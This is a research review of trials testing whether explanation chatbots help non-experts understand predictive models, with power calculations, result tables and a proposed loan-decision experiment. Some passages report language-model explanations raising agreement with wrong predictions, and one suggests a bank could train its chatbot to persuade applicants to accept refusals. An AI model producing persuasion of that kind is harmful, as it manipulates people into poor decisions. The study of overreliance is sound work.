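A small trial can miss a real benefit. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning that if the true difference is as large as they expect, they have a four in five chance of detecting it. They express the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. With n people in each of two groups and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the smallest difference they can reliably detect is about

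2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

The last column of this table applies the result to a test on which the standard deviation is 20 percentage points.

| People per group | Smallest detectable difference | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | about 0.9 | 18 |
| 53 | about 0.55 | 11 |
| 200 | about 0.28 | 5.6 |

The formula gives 0.86 for 21 people, or about 0.9 after a correction for small samples. Because the formula uses a square root, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

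The bike-rental trial averaged 21 people per group, and Xuan and colleagues planned for 53. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged 309 participants, or about 51 per group if divided among the six groups above.

A trial of 21 people per group could detect only a very large benefit. If it found no difference at all, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 standard deviations in the chatbot's favour to 0.6 against it. With 200 per group, the range would shrink to about 0.2 either way, which would rule out a moderate benefit.

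### A trial that would answer the main question

The experiment should mainly test whether non-experts understand a predictive model better, and make better decisions, with a language-model chatbot than with the same information in writing. It could randomly assign 1,200 people without machine-learning training to the six groups, 200 in each. The loan model would be right about 70 per cent of the time, with some systematic errors, and all participants would learn its accuracy at the start.

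| Stage | Explanation tool | Task | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | on | Study eight past applications and their outcomes | 15 |
| Understanding | off | Predict the model on new cases, find its errors, and say what an explanation cannot show | 20 |
| Decisions | on | Judge 20 new applications before and after seeing the prediction | 40 |

The model would be wrong about six of the 20 new applications. Participants would state their confidence as a percentage, earn a bonus for accuracy and rate their trust and satisfaction at the end. Kruschel and colleagues paid £7.46 plus a bonus of up to £8 for sessions of a similar length. At those rates, paying the participants would cost at most about £18,600 before any website fees.

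The main comparison in the preregistration would be between the language-model chat and the written questions and answers. The two main outcomes would be the score for predicting the model and the accuracy of the final decisions. Because there are two, each would be tested at the 2.5 per cent level, which raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to about 0.31. RAIR, RSR, calibration and the other comparisons would be secondary.

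The analysis should keep everyone in their assigned group, even people who barely used the chatbot. Those who ask many questions may be more motivated to begin with, so leaving out the rest would undo the random assignment. Researchers should also check the chatbot's replies against the model's output. If the chatbot group did badly, this check would help show whether the chatbot gave wrong answers or people failed to learn from right ones.

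A short extra task could test whether participants can act on the chatbot's explanations. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that research on explaining models should propose concrete actions and test their effects against simpler alternatives. In this task, each participant could play a refused loan applicant and choose one change to make. The researchers would update any linked inputs, such as debt as a share of income after a pay rise, and run the model to see whether it now approved the loan.

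If the language-model group predicted the model's outputs better than the group with the written page, tailored conversation would have helped beyond the information itself. If the scripted chat did just as well as the language model, a bank could use the scripted chat and avoid the risk of invented reasons. A rise in RAIR with a similar fall in RSR would suggest that the chatbot had made people more willing to follow the model but no better at judging when to follow it.

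These results might not hold for professionals. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on lay people or crowd workers, and about half of all 22 acknowledged this as a limitation. A bank planning to give the chatbot to its loan officers would need to repeat the trial with them, since they may already know for which kinds of borrower the model is inaccurate.

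## Do people understand the model better after talking to the chatbot?

A chatbot can help people find facts about a model without teaching them how the model works. Nguyen and colleagues found that people did much better with a tool-calling chatbot than with TalkToModel, and needed 1.3 turns per correct answer instead of 2.7. But the study tested only whether people could find facts. It used questions that the chatbot's replies could settle, let people keep the chatbot open while they answered, and didn't test what they could do without it.

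Four trials have tested people after the conversation ended.

### A chatbot trained to explain image classifiers

In the first attempt, *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), participants chatted with what they thought was an AI system about an image classifier, a model that names the object in a photograph. An expert in explainable AI actually typed the replies. After the conversation, participants were better at using explanations to pick the most accurate of three classifiers. But the researchers compared them only with their own earlier scores, so practice alone might explain the improvement.

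In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then replaced the expert with a chatbot called EMCEE. They had only 60 real conversations, too few to train on, so they generated more with LLaVa-1.5, an older open language model that accepts images as well as text. In each of five rounds, the model generated 2,000 conversations about explanations, a filter removed turns that seemed false, and the model trained on the rest. A penalty on words from earlier conversations kept the new ones varied.

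The filter was a small classifier trained on 1,500 sentences about machine learning, half true and half false. Students supplied 500 by copying true sentences from class notes and altering them to make false ones. GPT-4 produced the rest, and experts checked them. One false sentence states that SHAP values exist only for a fixed set of cases. The turns that the filter removed included a claim that one explanation method had no limitations.

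The filter classified 79.5 per cent of new sentences correctly. Human raters later found an error rate of roughly 28 per cent in LLaVa-1.5's answers. If 28 of every 100 turns are false, and the filter does equally well on true and false turns, it would keep about 57 true turns and 6 false ones for the chatbot to learn from. That would cut the false share from 28 to 9 per cent, but the filter would also discard 15 true turns.

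For the trial, Zhang and colleagues recruited 60 people through an online forum and university emails, and randomly divided them into three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE and another to LLaVa-1.5 without the extra training. The third spent 15 minutes rereading the explanation and its description. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and two other attribution methods that mark the parts of a photograph that influenced the classifier. Each method's explanations went to five people in each group.

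Everyone took the same test before and after. They saw five photographs, each given the same label by three classifiers, along with the parts of the photograph each classifier had relied on. If all three recognised a zebra, one might have relied on the stripes, ears and mane, and another on the grass. Participants had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on other images. The researchers chose photographs for which the better classifiers had the more sensible explanations, so people who could read the explanations had a good chance of choosing correctly. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

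These are the averages across the four explanation methods. Participants rated their understanding and trust on seven-point scales.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Change in self-rated understanding | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| LLaVa-1.5 | 46% | 54% | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The rereading group barely improved, so practice doesn't explain EMCEE's gain. Both chatbots let people ask whatever they liked, which suggests the difference between them came from the quality of the answers. People who talked to LLaVa-1.5 felt they understood much more, but their scores rose by only 8 points.

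EMCEE's gain was largest for SHAP, where scores rose from 48 to 80 per cent. Scores for a method called Integrated Gradients rose from 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing, to 44 per cent. Each of these figures comes from only five people, so the differences between methods are uncertain.

The 40 people who used a chatbot asked 358 questions, or about nine each. Of these, 168 were about the explanation on the screen, such as what the colours in a SHAP picture meant. Another 103 went beyond that explanation, such as what would happen if part of an animal were hidden. The other 87 were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is.

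Three raters checked 30 answers from each chatbot. They judged 83 per cent of EMCEE's answers and 72 per cent of LLaVa-1.5's to be factually correct. For questions about the explanation on the screen, they found 83 per cent of EMCEE's answers easy to understand, compared with 63 per cent of LLaVa-1.5's. EMCEE improved people's scores and raised their trust in the explanations even though the raters judged about one in six of its answers to be wrong.

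The trial's main weakness is that the rereading group received no new information, while the chatbots could add facts about how each method works. One fact useful for this test, that a good classifier relies on several distinctive parts of an object, would fit in a single printed sentence. The trial shows that good answers helped, but not that people needed a conversation to get them.

### The same answers, all at once or one at a time

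*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups that received the same kinds of explanation. One group saw all the explanations together in a report. The other clicked on questions in a list and saw the answers one at a time in a chat window. The system had no language model, so it resembles the scripted chat in the six-group comparison described earlier.

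The predictive model estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the answer for ten people without any help. Then, for each of ten more cases, they made a guess, saw the model's prediction and its explanations, and predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of the case. In the final test, they had to predict, without explanations, the model's output for the original ten people.

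The two groups' initial guesses were about equally good, but the people who had clicked on questions did better on the final test (p = 0.004). The paper compares ranks instead of percentages. Its figures imply that a randomly chosen person who had clicked on questions would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65 per cent of the time. This is a moderate benefit, equivalent to roughly 0.55 standard deviations.

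The people who clicked on questions didn't feel they understood the model better and weren't more confident in their final answers, so ratings alone would not have shown the benefit. They also did no better on the altered cases during the learning phase, which leaves it unclear when the benefit arose.

Within that group, people who asked more questions about individual attributes, such as what would happen if one value changed and the others stayed the same, tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.51, so these questions accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. Motivated people may both ask more questions and learn more, so the correlation doesn't show that the questions caused the learning. The highest scorers typically asked which attributes mattered most before exploring them one by one. Both the highest and the lowest scorers, however, rated "what if" questions about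 individual attributes as the least useful.

The result has a serious weakness, because the researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They left out people who didn't finish, failed attention checks or rushed. They also left out anyone who justified a final answer by citing "work-life balance", an attribute they had filled with random values, which the explanations always ranked last. This helps catch inattentive people, but it also removes people who failed to learn what the explanations showed, which is part of what the trial was measuring. If more people failed to learn this with one format than with the other, leaving them out could shrink or exaggerate the difference between the groups.

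### A weak model, with a chatbot or a written page

The bike-rental trial compared a language-model chatbot with a page of written answers. Kruschel and colleagues used a model that predicts hourly rentals from the weather, time and season. It adds up a separate curve for each input, and everyone in the trial could see the curves. Training the model on too little data raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds.

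All 42 participants made business decisions in their jobs. They began with 16 practice cases, in which they saw the model's prediction, made their own and then learned the true number. During this phase, they could consult either the chatbot or the written page. They then made predictions for similar cases without that help. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model behaved and eight about where it made its largest errors.

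| Measure | Chatbot | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in rentals (lower is better) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (model alone) |
| Questions about the model | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about its errors | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

Both groups made better predictions than the model, with an average error of 99.3 rentals overall. The improvement is far too large to be chance, but it may not have come from the chatbot or the written page. Everyone had practised with feedback, and most people already know that fewer people cycle in strong winds. The trial had no group without assistance, so it can't separate these causes. Participants also identified the model's weak spots only about a third of the time, so they may have corrected its predictions without knowing where it went wrong.

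The differences between the chatbot and the written page were small, and none was statistically significant. A difference of three percentage points on an eight-question test is about a quarter of a question. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that even a much larger sample would probably not change the result much, because the observed effect was so small.

Their own figures don't support that conclusion. For the questions about the model, they report a t value of 0.49, which is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance from one trial to another). The range of plausible true differences follows from this:

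standard error = 3 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 6 percentage points

95% interval ≈ 3 ± (2 × 6) = −9 to +15 percentage points

The results are therefore compatible with a chatbot that raises scores from 47 to 62 per cent, and with one that lowers them to 38 per cent. By the same method, the interval for finding errors runs from about −7 to +13 points. For predictions, the chatbot might reduce the average error by 10 rentals or increase it by 15. (The published averages are rounded, so these ranges are approximate.)

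The interval for understanding runs from about −0.45 to +0.75 standard deviations, which includes the benefit of 0.55 that Mindlin and colleagues' figures imply for clickable questions. If the bike-rental chatbot had a benefit of that size, a trial with 21 people per group would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it.

A trial of 42 people can't establish that the chatbot made little practical difference. Kruschel and colleagues would be right about that if the true difference were the 3 points they observed. A larger trial would then confirm it, but would need about 700 people per group to distinguish 3 points from zero.

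They also suggest reasons why this chatbot might not have helped. People made only modest use of its help, although they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study. The task may have been too simple to prompt many questions, and the curves may already have shown most of what people needed to know.

### What people read into a correct chart

People can also misunderstand the explanation itself, as the credit card interviews described at the start showed.

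*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) had already found this problem in an online study of 200 people. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. For each kind, they judged one statement that the explanation could settle and one that it couldn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, one chart showed how important each medical measurement was to the model overall, but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants then judged the statement that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, for which the right answer was "cannot infer".

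For all four kinds of explanation, people did worse on statements that the explanation couldn't settle than on those it could. They were good at reading a map of how two inputs affect a prediction (85 per cent correct) and fairly good at reading the importance chart (68 per cent). Only about half correctly read a counterfactual or a display of the model's whole structure. But people were no better at recognising what the two easier charts left out, and they were best at recognising the limits of counterfactuals. Those who misread an explanation tended to be more confident than those who recognised its limits.

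The newer interviews suggest why extra charts may not help. One person ranked inputs by the shape of their ICE curves, then saw a feature attribution that seemed to match their ranking and took this as confirmation that the curves were a good way to rank inputs. Another person read about feature attribution with the help of an ordinary chatbot, but still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot gave them correct information but didn't tell them what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

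Xuan and colleagues therefore borrowed an approach from research on teaching. People are more likely to give up a misconception if a text identifies it, explains why it is wrong and offers a correct alternative. Their chatbot, Explanation Navigator, does this in four steps.

Suppose our applicant looks at ICE curves for the loan formula. The curve for clean history is steepest, so the applicant asks, "Was my payment record the main reason for the refusal?"

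1. The chatbot identifies what the applicant wants to know, which is how the inputs rank in importance for this score.
2. It checks whether the chart on the screen can answer that. The researchers wrote an entry for each type of chart, covering its purpose, how it is made and what it can't show. According to the entry for ICE curves, they vary one input at a time and so can't rank the inputs.
3. It tells the applicant about this limit. The curve shows how the score would change with a different payment record, not how much the present record contributed.
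4. It provides a chart that does answer the question. Code computes the SHAP values, which are −8 for debt share, −5 for income and +3 for clean history. The chatbot explains why this chart is suitable, and the applicant can see that the payment record actually helped.

When the answer is in the chart on the screen, the chatbot replies from the chart. The system runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and chose the right tool for 83 of the 100 trial questions checked.

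### Testing the four steps

About half of the trial's 316 participants saw SHAP charts, and the rest saw ICE curves. For each type of chart, one group received only the chart and a short note about what it showed. A second group also had a chatbot that stopped after the third step, so it stated the limits but didn't offer another chart. The third group had the full Explanation Navigator. People with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two loan applicants.

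The researchers then removed the chatbot and showed everyone charts for two new applicants. Participants answered ten questions, and the right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Questions | Chart alone | Limits stated | Limits and a second chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| SHAP, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| ICE, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

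For ICE curves, the full version also raised accuracy on answerable questions, by 13.4 points compared with the chart alone.

These are large improvements, and people had learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If they had only learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, their accuracy on the answerable questions would have fallen, but it rose. With the full version and a SHAP chart, people chose "cannot tell" for 65.7 per cent of the questions where it was correct. They chose it for at most 19.6 per cent of the answerable questions, since that is the share they got wrong.

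What they learned may still be narrow. Only the chatbot groups received instructions to find out what the chart could and couldn't show, along with suggested questions that resembled the test. One suggestion was to ask whether a better payment rate would raise the applicant's score, and the test included a question about whether having more loans would raise or lower it. People may have learned which of a few familiar questions each chart could answer. That is useful, but the trial doesn't show whether they would recognise the limits of an unfamiliar chart. It also didn't test whether they could predict what the model would do for a new applicant.

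The chatbot groups also spent more time on the study, averaging 15.7 minutes with a chatbot that stated limits and 16.2 with the full version, compared with 10.1 with the chart alone. The extra time may explain part of the improvement over the chart alone. It is unlikely to explain the benefit of the second chart, because the two chatbot groups took almost equally long.

A more important gap is the lack of a group with an ordinary chatbot, which would answer each question with a suitable chart but say nothing about the limits of the first one. The SHAP results for unanswerable questions show what is missing:

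| | No second chart | Second chart |
|---|---|---|
| Limits not stated | 28.7% | not tested |
| Limits stated | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the ordinary chatbot had not reliably corrected misreadings in the interviews. But only nine people were interviewed, and each used the chatbot to revisit a single explanation. If an ordinary chatbot had scored 60 per cent in the trial, stating the limits would have added little, whereas at 30 per cent the second chart would have been of little use without them. The missing result matters more because the second chart had such a large effect. For ICE curves, it added 26 points, while stating the limits added 18.

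The trial also had no group that was given a written list of limits. No ICE curve can rank an applicant's inputs, so a bank could print this under every chart. In the experiment by Tešić and Hahn described earlier, a short note about correlation and causation undid most of the misleading effect of counterfactuals. A similar note might achieve some of what the chatbot did with almost no effort.

Stating an explanation's limits may also make it less appealing. When the chatbot stated the limits of a SHAP chart without offering another chart, people rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people who saw only the chart did. The rating recovered when the chatbot also offered a second chart. Even when it did both, people often misread the explanations, giving definite answers to about a third of the unanswerable questions about SHAP and two-fifths of those about ICE curves.

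### Why the results differ

Three of the trials found a benefit, but the bike-rental trial didn't. This may be only because it was small, though its design also differed from the others.

| Trial | What the comparison group had | Use of the chat | Result with the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The same explanation to reread | About nine questions each | Better at choosing a classifier |
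| Mindlin and colleagues | The same kinds of explanation in a report | Ready-made questions in ten rounds | Better at predicting the model |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Written answers on similar topics | Optional and modest | No clear difference |
| Xuan and colleagues | A chart and a short note | At least ten questions each | Better at recognising a chart's limits |

The results probably depend most on what the comparison group received. In the trials of EMCEE and Explanation Navigator, the chatbot gave people information that the comparison group never saw. A printed page with the same information would probably have produced some of the benefit. In the bike-rental trial, the comparison group did get such a page, and the chatbot's advantage was too small to detect.

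People also need to use a chatbot to learn from it. Explanation Navigator's users had to ask enough questions before they could continue, while the bike-rental participants could ignore the help. A bank's customers could ignore it too, so the bike-rental trial may better indicate what a chatbot would achieve in practice.

The tests also differed in how closely they matched the conversations. Explanation Navigator taught people what a chart could and couldn't show, and the test covered exactly that. The bike-rental test covered patterns in curves that both groups could see while learning, so the chatbot had less to add.

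The trial by Mindlin and colleagues is the best evidence that interaction itself helps, because both groups had access to the same kinds of explanation. But it used ready-made questions and fixed answers, which a bank could offer without a language model. Only the bike-rental trial compared free conversation with written answers, and it was too small to be conclusive. Kruschel and colleagues plan a fuller study that compares no assistance, written answers and a chatbot, and includes a model whose workings people can't see.

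## Do people make better decisions, or only agree with the model more?

A loan officer doesn't need to fully understand a model to use it well, but does need to recognize which predictions to reject. A chatbot could help by showing when a prediction has a weak basis, but it could also make every prediction sound reasonable. The officer would then accept more predictions, both right and wrong, and might make no more correct decisions than before.

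### The same advice in five forms

He and colleagues tested this in their loan trial with 306 people, about three-quarters of whom had no background in machine learning. Each person judged ten applications using eleven facts such as income, loan amount and credit history, first alone and then with the model's prediction. The model was right 70 per cent of the time.

Five groups of about 61 people took part. The first saw only the prediction. The second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals. The third and fourth got the same explanations in a chat window by clicking on ready-made questions. In the fourth group, the chat also showed how the model used the three facts that each person had relied on at first. The fifth could type any question to a GPT-4 chatbot, which chose an explanation method and put the result into words.

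| Group | Correct decisions | Agreement with the model | Good advice accepted (RAIR) | Bad advice resisted (RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat with buttons and reminders | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Language-model chat | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

The last two columns cover only cases in which the person at first disagreed with the model.

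The differences in correct decisions between the groups were not statistically significant. No group reached 70 per cent, the score they would have got by always following the model. But all four groups with explanations agreed with the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, and resisted its bad advice significantly less. The language-model group also resisted bad advice significantly less than the dashboard group. Only the plain chat with buttons significantly increased people's acceptance of good advice.

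Each application had just two possible answers, so we can work out from the averages where the extra agreement went. Suppose the model was wrong about exactly three of the ten applications. People in the language-model group agreed with 8.9 predictions on average and made 6.3 correct decisions. A decision is correct if the person follows a right prediction or rejects a wrong one, so

right ones followed + wrong ones followed = 8.9

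right ones followed + (3 − wrong ones followed) = 6.3

By this calculation, people with the chatbot followed 6.1 right predictions and 2.8 wrong ones on average, compared with 5.3 and 2.1 for people who saw only the prediction. The chatbot group therefore followed 0.8 more right predictions and 0.7 more wrong ones, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The chatbot group followed more than nine in ten of the model's wrong predictions.

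The 11 per cent figure for the language-model group warrants some caution. He and colleagues had not preregistered this group, and the figure comes from few cases per person, since each person met only about three wrong predictions and would have agreed with some of them from the start. But the main finding doesn't depend on this group, because people in the three preregistered groups with explanations also resisted bad advice at most about half as often as people who saw only the prediction.

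In their abstract, He and colleagues claim that the conversational interface gave people a better understanding of the model than the dashboard did, but their hypothesis test did not support this. People's ratings of their understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two chats with buttons. The one objective measure compared the three facts people said had mattered most to their decision with the model's SHAP ranking. The language-model group scored significantly worse on it than the other three groups with explanations, but someone who understood the model and disagreed with it would also have scored badly.

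The language-model group didn't report unusually high trust in the model, so a bank that relied on trust surveys would have missed the problem. The group's ratings tended to be a little lower than those of the other groups with explanations, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Explanations that nobody could question

People can also come to agree with a model more without any conversation. Marusich and Dhooghe ran a preregistered trial in which GPT-4o predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and explained its own predictions. The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive text. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, but participants could not reply.

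Each person judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one. The type of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often with the neutral text than with the prediction alone. As the text became more persuasive, reliance levelled off and then fell back with the most extreme version, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising.

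In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and Dhooghe found that much of the extra reliance came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. When people saw only the prediction, they were noticeably more willing to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong, and the explanations weakened this difference. About 30 per cent of people who saw the prediction alone or the neutral text did better than GPT-4o, compared with about 23 per cent of those who saw persuasive text, but this difference could be due to chance.

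Participants in this trial saw the prediction before deciding, so the trial can't measure resistance to bad advice as directly as the loan trial did. But the two trials used different tasks, models and explanations, and in both, participants agreed with the model more, with no clear gain in accuracy.

The type of mistake people make can matter as much as how many they make. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press article from iStart, describes an experiment in which people decided which ideas should go forward. Narrative explanations made them especially likely to follow the AI's recommendations to reject an idea, including ideas that a panel of experts wanted to keep. If loan officers reacted the same way, they would wrongly reject more applicants who should have got the loan.

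### The average over many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 27 articles measuring how often people chose correctly between two options. People who had a prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the prediction alone by only 0.09. Nearly all of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

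In the loan trial, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 11 percentage points. On that scale, Haag's estimate of 0.09 standard deviations is a gain of about 1 point, or one more correct decision in every hundred. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.01 to 0.16, so even the top of the range is a gain of less than 2 points.

The true average may be even smaller. Haag rated each experiment for its risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterward.

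| Risk of bias | Gain from adding an explanation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk experiments, the overall gain is 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar past cases. The analysis didn't assess conversation separately, so it doesn't show whether chatbots do better or worse than other explanations. Given its results, though, the explanations that chatbots present are unlikely to bring a large benefit in an ordinary classification task.

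Explanations can help a lot on some tasks even if their average effect is near zero. Two experiments from 2026 found much larger gains than any in the loan trial.

### Law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. The students were in four groups of 20, and three of the groups received something in addition to the answers.

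| Help | Correct overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With a probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which no group in the loan trial managed. They were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60 per cent, but they still missed more than half of its mistakes.

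The groups were small, but a 24-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on correcting mistakes is weaker, because each student saw only four wrong answers. The paper also gives the same test result for corrected mistakes and overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how the students would have done alone.

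The benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles. In a second experiment, 100 students had to find the missing picture in a pattern, again with an AI that was right on six of ten puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 24.6 per cent to more than 50, but adding an explanation of any type didn't raise it significantly further. When the AI was wrong, students who read a language model's explanation found the right answer only 16.2 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations may be harder to apply to pictures than to verbal questions, though the two experiments also used different AI models.

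### Explanations trained on people's decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a language model to write explanations that lead people to the right answer. In the main task, people judged whether a person or an AI had written a short online post. The explanations listed things to look for, such as informal phrases or neatly balanced sentences, but did not include a verdict.

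1. Volunteers made 21,263 decisions with the help of explanations from three leading language models. They were right 51.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.
2. The researchers trained a small program on these decisions to predict how people would respond to a given post and explanation. When it had to say which of two explanations for the same post had helped people more, it was right 64 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.
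3. They then used this program to train Qwen 3.6, an open language model. Qwen wrote eight explanations for each post, and each earned a reward equal to the logarithm of the predicted chance that a reader would decide correctly. Because of the logarithm, raising that chance from 50 to 60 per cent earned more than raising it from 80 to 90.

In the final experiment, 1,277 new participants judged posts not used in training. Their estimated accuracy was 63.8 per cent with the trained explanations and 50.2 per cent with no explanation. On a second task, guessing an American politician's party from a speech, the same method raised accuracy from 50.7 to 61.7 per cent.

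Other kinds of training helped much less. The researchers also trained versions of Qwen on which explanations people preferred, on whether Qwen's own verdict was right, and on decisions by a language model simulating a participant. None of these got people above 55.2 per cent. As with satisfaction ratings, people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them.

The gain came largely from AI-written posts. For these posts, 81.4 per cent of the trained explanations pointed to signs of AI, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the other explanations, which often pointed to signs of a human author. The trained explanations may therefore have worked partly by hinting at Qwen's own answer.

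No group saw the model's verdict stated outright, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations help people more than a plain prediction would. They may not, because Qwen was right 76.4 per cent of the time when it acted as a participant on the earlier set of posts. People who just followed its answers might have scored higher than those who read its explanations. The experiment's comparison with no explanation resembles the comparison in Haag's analysis that gave 0.52, not the one that gave 0.09.

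### Why explanations help in some tasks

One plausible reason is that the reader can check some explanations against the case itself. Take a simple argument like those in reasoning tests: everyone with a clean record got a loan, Maria got a loan, so Maria has a clean record. If a chatbot claims that the conclusion follows, a careful reader can see without any outside information that it doesn't, because the bank may also have lent to people without clean records.

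A loan application doesn't show whether the applicant will repay. If the chatbot says that a debt share of 40 per cent makes default likely, the officer can check the figure but not the claim about default. A fluent explanation then makes the officer more confident without giving them anything more to check.

The form of the explanation may matter too. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two on each possible answer and showed students the unedited text, so students could compare the arguments for each answer. An explanation that argues only for the AI's choice gives the reader less to compare.

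Another experiment with law-school admission questions suggests that being able to check advice isn't enough for people to use it well. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 online workers two LSAT questions each. The workers answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that argued for one answer, and then answered again. The researchers made the advice wrong half the time. Accuracy rose from 36.0 to 46.1 per cent, still below the 50 per cent that people would have scored by always following the advice. They would have scored 62.1 per cent if they had chosen the right answer whenever either their first answer or the advice was correct.

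The comments on every option may explain the contrast with the 72.5 per cent in the newer study, but the studies also differed in many other ways. ChatGPT-5 is a stronger model and made its mistakes without being told to, whereas Bo and colleagues had GPT-4o give wrong advice on purpose. The students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer, while the online workers could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents in all. A direct test would give the same people the same questions and vary only whether the chatbot discussed one option or all of them.

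The work by Shu and colleagues suggests that whether a chatbot improves people's decisions also depends on what its developers trained it to achieve. Ordinary training rewards answers that are correct or that people like, but such answers don't necessarily help the reader decide well. A bank could in principle train its chatbot on loan officers' decisions, but it would have to wait until it knew which borrowers had repaid. The bank could also misuse the method to make the chatbot more persuasive, by rewarding explanations that get applicants to accept a refusal instead of those that lead to correct decisions.

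### The feeling of understanding

He and colleagues suggest that explanations increased overreliance through an illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists first showed it with everyday things such as bicycles and tides. People rated their understanding highly, then lowered their rating after trying to explain how these things work.

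A SHAP chart could easily have this effect. Suppose a loan officer has read several charts in which a high debt share lowered the score. The officer knows which inputs the model uses and whether each raises or lowers the score, and may feel able to predict the score for a new applicant. But if the bank also takes off points for combining a low income with a high debt share, as in the earlier example, the charts don't show that rule. The officer would discover that something was missing only when trying to work out a new applicant's score.

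In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested the idea with people who had no technical background, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants played private lenders and studied a table of 16 loan requests, with the cells shaded according to their SHAP values. The requests came from a public loan dataset that He and colleagues later used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell after the researchers tested it.

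This is direct evidence that people can overestimate what they have learned from SHAP values, though a hard test might lower anyone's confidence a little. The study measured understanding rather than reliance, so it doesn't show that the illusion makes people follow bad advice. It also used a table, not a chatbot.

The loan trial provides only indirect evidence for the remaining step. People who rated their understanding, the explanations' usefulness and their trust more highly also tended to over-rely more. The illusion could produce that pattern, but so could a general readiness to believe what an AI says. He and colleagues didn't measure whether people's ratings dropped when they had to explain the model.

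Other results are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. In a small experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three steps. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent but barely changed their confidence. Reading or viewing an explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues had also found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

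A trial could test whether the illusion causes overreliance by having half the participants predict the model's output for a new applicant before each decision. If it does, those participants should become less sure of what they know and resist more bad advice than the other half. If they became less sure but followed the model just as often, something else would have to be the cause.

### What reduces overreliance, and at what cost

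The simplest remedy is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. Bo and colleagues count this as a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept advice. Other forms delay the advice or leave out its conclusion. According to He and colleagues, earlier research found that such designs can reduce overreliance. But Shu and colleagues point out that in the same research, people gave the most helpful design the lowest ratings.

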